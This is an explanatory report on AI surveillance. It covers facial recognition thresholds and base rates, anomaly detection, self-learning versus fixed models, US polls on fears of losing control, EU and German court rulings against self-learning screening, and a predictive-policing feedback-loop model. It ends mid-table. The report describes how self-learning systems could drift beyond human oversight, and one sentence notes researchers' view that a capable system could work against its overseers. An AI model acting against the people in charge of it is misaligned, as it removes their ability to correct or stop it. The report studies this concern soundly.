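# Public fears that AI surveillance could learn from mass data and act beyond human oversight

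## How AI surveillance works and what overseeing it means

AI surveillance is the use of machine learning to watch, identify, search for or rate people from camera footage, records or communications. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. Police forces are the best-known users, but shops, universities and government departments use it too.

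AI surveillance systems do five main jobs. They match faces or number plates against a list, flag unusual behaviour on video, follow a person from camera to camera, search databases that used to be separate, and rate people for risk. A single product can do several at once, but each job works differently and goes wrong in different ways. Whether a system could "learn" and escape human control depends a good deal on which job it does.

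### Matching faces and number plates

Number plate recognition is the simple case. The software reads the characters on a plate and checks them against a watchlist, a list of people or vehicles its users have chosen to look for. If it reads the plate correctly and the list is up to date, the result is right.

Faces are harder, because no two pictures of a person are quite the same. A facial recognition program turns each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and scores how alike two templates are. Developers train the program by running large numbers of labelled pictures through it and adjusting it until pictures of the same person score as alike and pictures of different people do not. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) warns that a program trained on too few pictures of Black people may misidentify them more often. The training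 pictures are separate from the watchlist and from the faces scanned in the crowd. In British police deployments, according to the guide, the software immediately deletes the face data of passers-by who match nobody, which leaves none of their data to train it on.

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they pass a camera. London's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, most of them from custody photographs, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as one from a doorbell camera, with a database of known faces. In England and Wales, all forces share a database of custody photographs for these searches. The software returns the most similar pictures, and a trained operator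 decides whether any of them shows the right person.

In a live search, the user sets a threshold for how alike two faces must be before the software raises an alert. A low threshold catches more of the people on the list but also produces more false alerts, which point to the wrong person. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured this trade-off in one product. It used recordings of 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and compared them with a list of about 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised the volunteers on 93.8% of their walks when their pictures were on the list, and gave 48 false alerts when they were not. At 63, it recognised them on 83.1% and gave no false alerts. At 45, about 5% of walks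 by Black women set off a false alert, while none by white women did.

### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alerts

Whether a false-alert rate of a fraction of a percent is negligible depends on the base rate, which is the share of people scanned who are being sought.

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are on the watchlist. The system detects 99% of those 100, which gives 99 true alerts, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which gives about 1,000 false ones. Since 99 of the roughly 1,099 alerts are right, an officer who approaches a flagged person has about a 9% chance of meeting the right one. More generally, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of people on the watchlist who are detected and *f* the share of everyone else wrongly flagged, the share of alerts that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is very small, most alerts are wrong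 unless *f* is even smaller.

The 0.1% in the example is realistic. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives it as the usual maximum in its *Key performance metrics* (2022), and adds that the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people the cameras scan.

A stricter threshold changes the results a great deal. The table applies the rates that the National Physical Laboratory estimated for a watchlist of 18,000 to the same imaginary crowd of a million people, 100 of whom are being sought.

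| Threshold | Sought people detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | about 1,200 | 7% |
| 50 | 92 | about 530 | 15% |
| 55 | 89 | about 175 | 34% |
| 60 | 87 | about 50 | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 means missing seven more sought people, but about 1,150 fewer strangers trigger an alert. The bottom row is uncertain because the laboratory saw only two false alerts at that setting and scaled the rate down from a list ten times as long. Raising the threshold also cannot make up for a very low base rate. If the crowd contained 10 sought people instead of 100, about 15% of alerts at the setting of 60 would be correct.

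London's figures look far better than any row of the table. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* and The Star together report that in the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces and had 2,077 alerts, ten of which it classed as false. That is a false-alert rate of 0.0003%, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, some 300 times lower than the College of Policing's ceiling. The base rate was also higher, since the true alerts alone come to about seven for every 10,000 faces, compared with one in the worked example. However, officers themselves decide which alerts count as false, and the count leaves out wanted people who walked past unnoticed. An accuracy figure means little unless one also knows the threshold, the size of the crowd and how many people in it the police are looking for.

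### Learning what is normal

Software that flags unusual behaviour uses a technique called video anomaly detection. In the common arrangement that *ComplexVAD* (2025) describes, developers train a model on footage that shows only ordinary activity at one place, and the model then flags whatever departs from it for a person to review. Developers don't have to supply a list to match against or a description of a crime, which is useful because footage of actual crimes is scarce.

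Anna Gielas, a historian of science writing for the Institute of Current World Affairs, gives the example of software that monitors a railway platform. After training on enough footage, it classifies a crowd surging towards the edge at 7:35 in the morning as the usual commute. One person drifting towards the same edge at noon, when mostly freight trains come through, is an anomaly and perhaps a reason to alert the staff. But the software has only detected a pattern of pixels that was rare in its training footage, and what is rare is not necessarily dangerous. Waiting two hours for a friend may be rare but harmless, while a pickpocket who works the morning rush every day is part of the usual pattern.

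What is normal also varies from place to place. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that a fight is normal inside a boxing ring but alarming in the audience a few metres away, and that cars may park along one stretch of a street but not the next. Most recent research has nonetheless focused on general models meant to work everywhere, many of which rely on large AI models trained on other material to define "abnormal". Mumcu and colleagues compared general models with models trained on a specific place, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three general methods that needed no training on the scene scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a collection of crime videos from many places. On footage of a single street, where the anomalies were things like jaywalking and illegal parking, they scored between 0.49 and 0.56.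 A fourth general method labelled every frame of the street as normal. Two models trained on that street reached 0.67, which is better than guessing but far from dependable. The comparison is small and includes only one street, but it suggests that a detector moved to a new place without local training may be poor at identifying what is abnormal there. *CRCL (2025)* describes the opposite error, in which software raises false alarms over ordinary behaviour because the scene is new.

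### Following, joining and rating

To follow a person across cameras, software has to decide whether images taken at different places and times show the same person, a task researchers call person re-identification. It often relies on clothing and build, since the face may not be visible. According to *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), errors can occur when the angle or lighting changes, when someone takes off a coat, or when similar backgrounds make two strangers look alike. Biometric Update reports that Track, a commercial tool from the American company Veritone, follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. The Marshall Project (2025) notes that police departments can use Track to get around rules on facial recognition because it does not use faces.

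The typical mistake here is a false join, in which the software treats two people as one. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital where one camera films somebody entering the pharmacy at 8:14 and another films a nurse crossing the lobby at 8:20, with no camera in the corridor between. If the software gives both figures the same identity, the record shows the nurse leaving the pharmacy, which no camera filmed. Both clips are genuine, so a guard who checks the footage may find nothing wrong.

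Automated data analysis software joins separate police or state databases and searches them for links, patterns or suspects. For example, it can link a telephone number in a witness statement to a vehicle, the vehicle to an address, and the address to everyone registered there. If it wrongly links two people, for instance because they have the same name, the error carries into every search that uses that link. Joining databases also makes function creep easy, which is the spread of a system from the purpose it was approved for to other purposes, because the data are already in one place.

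Risk rating gives each person a score or a category. Developers may train the software on past outcomes such as arrests, but arrest records reflect where officers looked as well as who broke the law. Officials may instead choose the criteria themselves. Gielas cites Human Rights Watch on China, where the authorities have treated using the back door and not socialising with neighbours as suspicious behaviour that can lead to detention and interrogation. A rating is harder to check than a match, because an officer can compare two photographs but can't tell by looking at someone whether "high risk" is correct.

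### Fixed models and self-learning systems

All five kinds of system learn from data while developers build them, but they may or may not go on learning once in use. A self-learning system changes its own criteria from new data while it runs. Other systems have a model that stays fixed between updates. The developer may collect new data and retrain the model, but the installed copy behaves differently only when somebody installs a new version. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act calls the ability to change while in use "adaptiveness", and says that an AI system could have it, not that every one does. The American FDA makes the same distinction for medical software. It calls a fixed algorithm "locked", and observes that one that keeps learning may later give a different answer to the same input than it did when the agency cleared it.

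Surrey Police and Sussex Police use a fixed model in their facial recognition vans. Their *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, completed in September 2025, describes software that runs on a computer inside the van, with no connection to the police network and no remote access for the supplier, NEC. The assessment calls for the National Physical Laboratory to test any new version before it is installed. It also acknowledges a drawback of this caution, which is that the software was already two years old.

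The system as a whole can change even when its model is fixed. Officers draw up a new watchlist for every deployment, and a senior officer can authorise a lower threshold. Either change can quickly alter which people are flagged to the police. But a person makes each change, and there should be a record of who made it and why.

A self-learning system lacks that moment of decision. A platform camera, for example, might keep updating what it treats as normal from the live picture. If people begin to sleep in the station entrance, it may flag them for a week and then stop, though nobody has decided that they no longer matter. Feedback loops are worse. Patrols go where the software sends them and record more offences there, and the software learns from those records to send patrols back. *Article 15* of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or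 reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a system keeps learning after deployment. In a British court case over South Wales Police's use of NEC's facial recognition software, the claimant's expert witness, Anil Jain, suggested that the software might continue to improve itself once deployed. NEC's head of facial recognition denied this, according to Biometric Update's *NEC tells UK court facial biometrics not scraped from internet*, and the company would not give details of its training data.

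### Forms of oversight

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) broadly defines human oversight as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence its actions or their consequences. In surveillance, oversight takes three main forms, which differ in when the person gets involved.

In human review, a person checks the machine's output before anyone acts on it. British police using live facial recognition call this adjudication. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), an officer assesses each alert and decides whether to approach the person, taking into account factors such as dim light or a lowered head. *Article 14* of the AI Act goes further for systems that identify people from their faces or bodies. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on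 it.

Under supervision with the power to stop, the system runs without approval of each step while a person watches and can intervene. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives the usual terms, "human-in-the-loop" for approval of each decision and "human-on-the-loop" for monitoring in real time. The AI Act also requires this power, including a stop button or equivalent. Those duties do not bind anyone yet, because lawmakers have postponed compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) records.

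An audit is an examination, after the fact, of a system's accuracy, records or use by someone other than its daily users. Auditors can't undo a wrongful stop, but they can find patterns that no single case reveals, such as a threshold that produces most of its false alerts among one group. Their findings can also lead to what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system instead of correcting one output at a time. What auditors can find depends on what they get to examine. The National Physical Laboratory's test covered only the algorithm, not how well officers weed out its mistakes. The AI Act requires suppliers to monitor their products after sale, but one of its recitals says this monitoring should not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces.

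### Three meanings of "beyond human oversight"

People who say AI surveillance could act beyond human oversight may mean any of three things. The example of a police van with a camera and a watchlist is enough to show how they differ.

"Beyond human oversight" can mean that the machine changes or acts without a human decision. The van in Surrey does neither, because its model is fixed and an officer decides whether to approach each person. That would change if the software rewrote its own matching criteria from the faces it scanned, or if an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without approval for each step, responded to an alert by searching the person's records and ordering a patrol. In the extreme case, called loss of control, the people responsible can no longer correct or stop the system. Keeping the model fixed and requiring approval for each action would deal with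 this problem.

Acting beyond human oversight can also mean that the human check exists but does not work. An officer beside the van might look at every alert but approve nearly all of them because the crowd is moving, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. On paper, a human still makes every decision. Using a fixed model does not solve this problem, but better training for officers, more time or fewer false alerts might.

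Acting beyond human oversight can also mean that the operators answer to nobody. The software may work as intended and officers may check each match carefully, while the force puts protesters on the watchlist and no court, regulator or journalist can find out or stop it. More accurate cameras make this problem worse. Gielas raises this concern when she writes that watching a population once took informants, police tails and clerks, any of whom might have second thoughts, and that software removes the need for them.

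## What people say they fear

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI and about government surveillance, but they rarely ask about the two together. People can easily read too much into the results, partly because headlines tend to merge three fears. One is that AI will escape human control. Another is that governments will use it to watch people and punish opponents. The third is that personal information will stop being private, no matter who has it. A person can have any one of these fears without the others. For example, someone who trusts the police completely may still worry that hackers will get into police files. The figures below are all American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

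### Losing control of AI

The highest figure comes from Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025). The polling company asked 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 how concerned they were about a list of issues surrounding AI, and 85% expressed some concern about "Loss of human oversight in AI use". Two weeks later, Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 adults and found that 67% expected AI to have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control", according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

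Neither pollster specified what would go wrong. A respondent who worried about oversight might have pictured a machine acting on its own, or an official approving its decisions without reading them. The Ipsos wording is even vaguer and could include job losses, which people might also be unable to control. In the same poll, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, about particular decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision who should get a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier slot for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved at all. The answers show that people want a person to decide, but a person who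 approves whatever the AI proposes is still making the final decision, and the answers give little indication of how carefully people expect that person to check.

People mention control much less often when nobody suggests it to them. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked about 1,500 of this group to give their main reason in their own words. Only 17%, equivalent to roughly one in ten of all adults, gave an answer about human control, split almost evenly between AI taking over and a lack of control over AI. Just 3% named privacy or security, and Pew's list of categories did not include surveillance. The 17% and Verasight's 85% can both be right, because people can worry about oversight when a pollster brings it up without considering it the main risk.

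Even those who mentioned control were not all thinking of runaway machines. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), one man in his sixties expected society to be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about lawmakers. Fewer people also fear the most extreme outcome. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", but only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race.

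### Misuse by governments

The same YouGov poll included "an increase in the power of surveillance states" among the possible results of AI, and 52% were very concerned about it. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a poll of 1,003 adult citizens from 15 to 18 June 2026, asked more directly about misuse, though the question did not mention AI. It asked how concerned people were that the US government could use surveillance powers to "target political opponents or suppress dissent", and 40% were very concerned and 32% somewhat concerned. A quarter said they had at some point decided against posting something or sending a message because the government might be monitoring it. Avoiding lawful behaviour for this reason is called a chilling effect. People may misremember what they held back, but this last question is about their past behaviour rather than how concerned they are.

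In the June poll, 57% believed the government was already using facial recognition to monitor citizens' faces in public, and 32% thought this included their own. About half (52%) said such monitoring was acceptable only when the person was under investigation for a crime, while 26% said it was never acceptable and 9% said it was always acceptable. Live facial recognition cannot meet the majority's condition, because the camera has to scan everyone who passes to find one suspect.

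Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports on a poll that asked about AI and government surveillance together. The company questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. It found that 53% were very concerned about "AI being used for mass surveillance of American citizens by the government". Asked to choose, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 30% called it necessary for safety. Republicans were fairly evenly divided, at 45% to 40%.

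There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Morning Consult did all its interviews in one day, during a public dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, although 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Few people would react well to the phrase "mass surveillance". The share who were very concerned also varied only from 53% to 56% across the six listed uses of AI, which ranged from misinformation to weapons that choose their own targets. This suggests that many respondents were expressing a general attitude to AI instead of weighing each use.

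People fear surveillance by technology companies as well as by governments. In June 2026, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% chose the government and 35% chose technology companies. A poll that covers only government surveillance will miss some of this fear.

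### Losing privacy

In every poll that covers privacy, far more people expect AI to harm it than to help it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of those adults, 71% said the increased use of AI would make people's personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. Balara (2026) reported in April that 63% of voters in a Fox News poll thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped.

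For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 what impact AI would have over the next ten years on "personal privacy and data security". Sixty-nine percent expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one. This was the worst balance of the 13 areas covered, which included jobs and children's safety online, though the centre had asked about seven of the areas a few months earlier.

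Using AI doesn't seem to reduce worry about privacy. On AI's impact on privacy, 68% of people who never use it were negative, compared with 69% of heavy users. The groups differed much more on its overall impact on the country, where 54% of people who never use it were negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. This makes it hard to attribute the worry about privacy to unfamiliarity with AI.

It is less clear what respondents are worried about, because "less secure" and "data security" bring to mind stolen passwords at least as much as cameras or police databases. Gottfried and colleagues did find that two-thirds (67%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly.

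### Does any poll ask about the combined fear?

None of these pollsters asked whether people fear surveillance systems that learn from data about whole populations and then act without human oversight. Verasight, Ipsos, Rutgers and Annenberg asked about AI but not about surveillance. Pew came a little closer in June 2025 when it asked what role AI should play in identifying crime suspects. Sixty-one percent favored a big or small role and 22% favored none, so people who rate AI as risky may still accept its use by police. YouGov's April poll and Morning Consult's covered both AI surveillance and the loss of human control, but as separate items.

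The questions that pollsters repeat every year are too broad to show how much of the public's concern about AI has to do with surveillance. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

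Separate poll questions give only a rough range for how many people have both fears. In YouGov's April poll, 57% were very concerned about human oversight and 52% about surveillance states, so between 9% (57 + 52 − 100) and 52% of adults were very concerned about both. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" raises the totals to 80% and 75%, and the overlap to between 55% and 75%. Even people with both fears may never have connected them. They might worry about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor and, separately, about the government reading their email.

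In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported that 80% of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security", even if that slowed AI development. Somebody who cares only about identity theft and somebody who fears a rogue machine would both have said yes, so a question that merges the fears doesn't show which one a person holds. There is slight evidence that people keep the subjects apart when they talk freely. YouGov let volunteers chat with an AI interviewer, and its software sorted what they said into 13 themes, with human primacy in one and privacy and surveillance in another. But the participants were not a representative sample, and the software, rather than the participants, separated the themes.

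### How answer scales and wording change the results

Verasight's 85% combines respondents who were extremely concerned (31.1%), very concerned (26.8%) and somewhat concerned (27.4%). Without the last group, the figure falls to 58%. The scale may have raised the total because it offered three levels of concern but only one answer for people who weren't concerned ("not at all"), so those who hardly cared might have chosen "somewhat". YouGov still found 80% on a similar item using a balanced scale, with two answers on each side, so Verasight's unbalanced scale probably added only a few points, far fewer than the 27 added by counting the "somewhat concerned" group.

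The table shows how that choice affects several of the polls. It includes YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which asked 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026 about the effects of technology in general.

| Poll | Subject of concern | Without "somewhat" | With "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Loss of human oversight in AI use | 58% | 85% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI reducing human oversight | 57% | 80% |
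| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI eroding personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI strengthening surveillance states | 52% | 75% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Technology's effect on government surveillance | 50% | 76% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | Surveillance powers used against opponents | 40% | 72% |

The three AI items in YouGov's spring poll come closest to directly comparing the three fears, but they don't produce a clear ranking. Oversight comes first in one column and privacy in the other. YouGov showed each person only 10 of its 15 items, so about 730 people rated each one and the margin of error is close to five points. Government surveillance worried about as many people when YouGov asked about technology in general as when it asked about AI. The two items were not identical, but this hints that much of the fear has little to do with AI in particular.

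Wording can change results just as much. In its June poll, YouGov asked the same 1,003 people three questions about surveillance and security. Asked whether the collection of phone and internet data was a justified way to combat terrorism and crime or an "unnecessary intrusion", 59% called it an intrusion. When YouGov offered a middle option, that the government strikes the right balance, 48% said it goes too far. Only 38% refused when asked whether they would give up more privacy if this resulted in less crime and terrorism. That last question assumes that surveillance works, which is a large part of what people disagree about. Naming a target has an even bigger effect. Three-quarters accepted government monitoring of the online activity of "suspected terrorists", but only 24% accepted it for "U.S. citizens", a group that can include suspected terrorists.

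Pollsters also define AI differently for respondents. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, began a 2024 survey by defining it as "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans". Pew's 2025 definition was milder, with AI learning tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The first definition sounds more like a machine that could get out of human control, and it would poorly describe a camera van running a fixed model. Palm and colleagues gave everyone the same definition, so we can't tell how much it influenced the answers.

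### Polls that camera makers paid for

Companies that sell cameras paid for two 2026 polls that look reassuring about AI cameras. The polls are more useful as examples of how sponsors get the results they want than as evidence of public opinion.

The Harris Poll carried out the first for LiveView Technologies (LVT). *Three-Quarters of Americans Want 'On/Off' Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026), in the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration, reported that 74% agreed that "municipalities and businesses" should be able to activate or deactivate a camera's AI features "based on their needs". That leaves the switch with the operator, although the title suggests that the public wants to be able to turn the cameras off. In another item, 79% agreed that businesses may use facial recognition to look for "known violent offenders". As with YouGov's suspected terrorists, the wording encourages agreement,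 because it presupposes that the list is accurate and will never include anyone else. People who worry about function creep fear that the list will be wrong or will grow to include others.

Axis Communications paid for the second poll, of more than 1,000 adults in July 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Public Comfort With Video Surveillance Grows, But Privacy Expectations Remain High* led with the finding that 58% were more comfortable with video surveillance than five years earlier. That includes 15% who were only "slightly" more comfortable, and without them the figure is 43%. The mildest answer also raised the total in Verasight's poll, but that total measured concern. Axis also found that 66%, a larger share than the 58% in the lead, were concerned about false positives or inaccurate information from AI surveillance, and the same share were concerned about misuse or mishandling of the information.

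## The view that self-learning surveillance could slip out of human control

Pollsters have not asked whether people fear surveillance systems that rewrite their own rules, but judges have taken the possibility seriously. In June 2022 the EU's highest court barred self-learning systems from screening air passengers. Eight months later Germany's constitutional court warned that such systems could put police technology beyond the state's oversight. The judges worried that software might change who comes under suspicion without anyone deciding on the change or being able to explain it afterwards. Some AI researchers go further than either court and argue that a capable enough system could work against the people in charge of it.

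### The EU ruling on air passengers

The EU case was about passenger name records, the files that airlines create when people book flights. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) lists itineraries, payment details, luggage weights and meal requests among their contents. Under a directive adopted in 2016, airlines must send the records for all flights between the EU and other countries to a special unit in the member state concerned. The unit's software checks the records against lists of wanted people and against criteria meant to pick out people the police do not yet know about. Janneke Gerards, a legal scholar, quotes an example from the European Commission in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023): a passenger who bought a ticket at the last moment, in cash, for a route popular with drug traffickers. Staff review each match before passing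 it on.

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 21 June 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

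Beyond the wording, the court gave reasons that apply well outside air travel. It may be impossible to work out why such a system flagged a particular passenger. If so, a human reviewer has little basis for checking the match, and it is hard for a passenger who suspects discrimination to challenge it in court. This reasoning came from the Advocate General, who advises the judges. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* reports his argument that human review is effective only if people can understand why the algorithm produced a match. That review mattered a great deal because in 2018 and 2019 it showed that at least five in six of the people flagged were wrong matches.

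The ruling therefore leaves people in control of the criteria. Officials must consider evidence pointing to innocence as well as guilt, and regularly review the criteria to reduce false matches. Member states must give reviewers clear rules for judging a match, and the units must document both the automated processing and the review. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, though they need not see the criteria themselves.

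Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling forbids. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that it covers only systems that change their criteria without any human intervention or review, or that are too opaque to challenge. On this reading, an agency could avoid the prohibition by choosing a system that combines machine learning with human decisions, or one that explains its results. Kuşkonmaz calls the ruling a de facto ban and doubts that agencies would easily find such a system, because a technical account of how a model works may not give a passenger the explanation the law requires. Neither reading settles whether software could propose new criteria every week if an official approved them all without much thought, since a person would formally have reviewed every change.

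### The German ruling on police databases

The German case began with Gotham, a system that the state of Hesse bought from the American software company Palantir in 2017 and ran as hessenDATA. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform drew automatically on three police databases, and police also used it to analyse telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. It had 2,099 authorised users, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The files covered witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the data was "uninvolved", because people became involved as soon as the police recorded anything about them.

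Two groups of complainants challenged the Hesse law and a nearly identical one in Hamburg, which the police there had never used. Both laws let the police analyse data to prevent serious crimes before any sign of a particular danger. The police in Hesse used this power in about 12,000 of their 14,000 cases.

Part of the court's reasoning concerned self-learning systems, which apply the profiles that officers have drawn up but also refine them, sometimes create new ones, and combine them in later stages of the analysis. The court warned that such systems can thereby "increasingly detach themselves from the human programming that created them". Their results become harder to check, and state oversight of the technology could become impossible. The judges added that private suppliers or foreign states might be able to manipulate the data unnoticed.

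On 16 February 2023 the court declared the Hamburg provision void but let Hesse's remain in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, police in Hesse needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, endangering lives or the security of the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone tapping, undercover work and similar measures. The court said that any future law letting police run such analyses before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. Other police uses of self-learning systems remain possible, but only with special safeguards.

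The court judged what the two laws allowed. Since neither law excluded self-learning systems, it did not matter to the ruling whether the police used them or whether the technology was ready. The court did not find that hessenDATA had taught itself anything, so the ruling explains how human control could lapse but is not evidence that it had.

### The argument in steps

Neither court set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the two rulings suggest one along these lines:

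1. The system updates itself from new data while in use.
2. The updates change whom it flags.
3. Reviewers cannot work out why it flagged a particular person.
4. Officials act on the flags anyway.
5. People therefore no longer control whom the state stops, searches or investigates.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and some are much stronger than others.

The people who build and buy a system decide whether it updates itself. The facial recognition vans in Surrey run a fixed model, and passenger screening in the EU uses criteria that officials set. But there is pressure to let systems learn because, as Gerards explains, a trained algorithm is like a snapshot and loses its relevance as the data about suspects and their habits change. Outsiders can also find it hard to learn what an agency has chosen. Kuşkonmaz describes three researchers who asked EU bodies about the risk indicators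 in a planned system for screening visitors who don't need a visa. Only Frontex, the EU's border agency, replied, and it denied that the system was AI.

Updates almost certainly change whom a system flags, since that is their purpose. For example, software might give a passenger two points for booking late and two for paying cash, and raise a flag at five. A passenger who did both has four points and is not flagged. The software then learns from recent convictions that traffickers tended to live far from the airport, and adds a point for distance. If the passenger lives far away, the same behavior now scores five points and raises a flag, although nobody decided that living far from an airport was suspicious. According to Gerards, distance from the airport can also hint at a person's ethnicity or religion, which an official might have noticed before approving the change.

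The claim that reviewers can't work out the reasons is weaker. In the example, they could read the list of points. They would have much more trouble if the software combined hundreds of factors, but this would be true even if it never learned anything new. The Federal Constitutional Court has said that rigidly programmed software can also be so complex that users and the people affected cannot follow it. A fixed face-matching model, for example, can be impossible to interpret. Opacity and self-learning are separate problems, since even a table of scores that changes every night can be clear if it is short. Self-learning does, however, make a reviewer's understanding of the system go out of date. Keeping a copy of every version would help because an auditor could then rerun an old decision, although this would not explain why the software made it.

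Gerards objects that human profiling has many of the same faults. The EU court wants officials to draw on their experience when they set criteria, but people also think in stereotypes, and it is far from clear that their profiles would produce fewer errors or be easier to understand. This objection is strong against the claim that people profile more fairly than machines. It is weaker against the argument about control, because a written criterion stays the same until somebody rewrites it, and a judge can ask that person why. Gerards also thinks that the procedures in the ruling, such as documentation and access for the courts, protect people better than human involvement does.

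The passenger figures suggest that officials don't have to act on flags they can't explain, since reviewers threw out at least five in six matches. However, those reviewers worked with criteria that people had set, and they saw only the passengers the software had flagged. If an update led the software to stop flagging a smuggling route, reviewers would see no matches from that route, and the change could go unnoticed for years.

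Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is ambiguous, because officials can lose control of the criteria their software uses without losing control of the system. Officials who can't explain the software can still switch it off or go back to last year's version. The loss is still serious, because they may be enforcing rules that nobody chose. They can correct this if they notice it, so much depends on how visible the change is.

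### How a system can drift on data it helped to create

Predictive policing software, which uses crime records to direct patrols, is prone to feedback loops because the patrols add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this problem with a simple mathematical model.

The model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls marked A or B, which stand for the crimes on record in each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area marked on it. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball with the same mark goes into the urn.

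Even if crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols don't even out. B's share of the balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of A and B balls. With one ball of each kind at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With six B balls and four A balls, B's final share averages 60%, even though it has no more crime than A. The officer never learns that the areas have equal crime, because the old records determine where the new ones come from.

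A small difference in crime leads to a more extreme result. Let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right share of patrols for B would be 11/21, or about 52%. But if *x* is B's share of the balls, the chance of adding a B ball on a given day is 0.11*x* and the chance of adding an A ball is 0.10(1 − *x*). The share of new balls that are marked B is therefore

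0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

When B has the correct 52% of patrols, it produces 55% of new records, which pushes its share of patrols up. With 55% of patrols, B produces a still larger share of new records, and so on. The process can settle only when B has either none or all of the patrols, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all of them.

This result describes where the process ends, not how long it takes. The table shows the model's approximate average course if each area starts with 100 recorded crimes and the officer makes one visit a day.

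| Visits that find a crime | Correct share for B | B's share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
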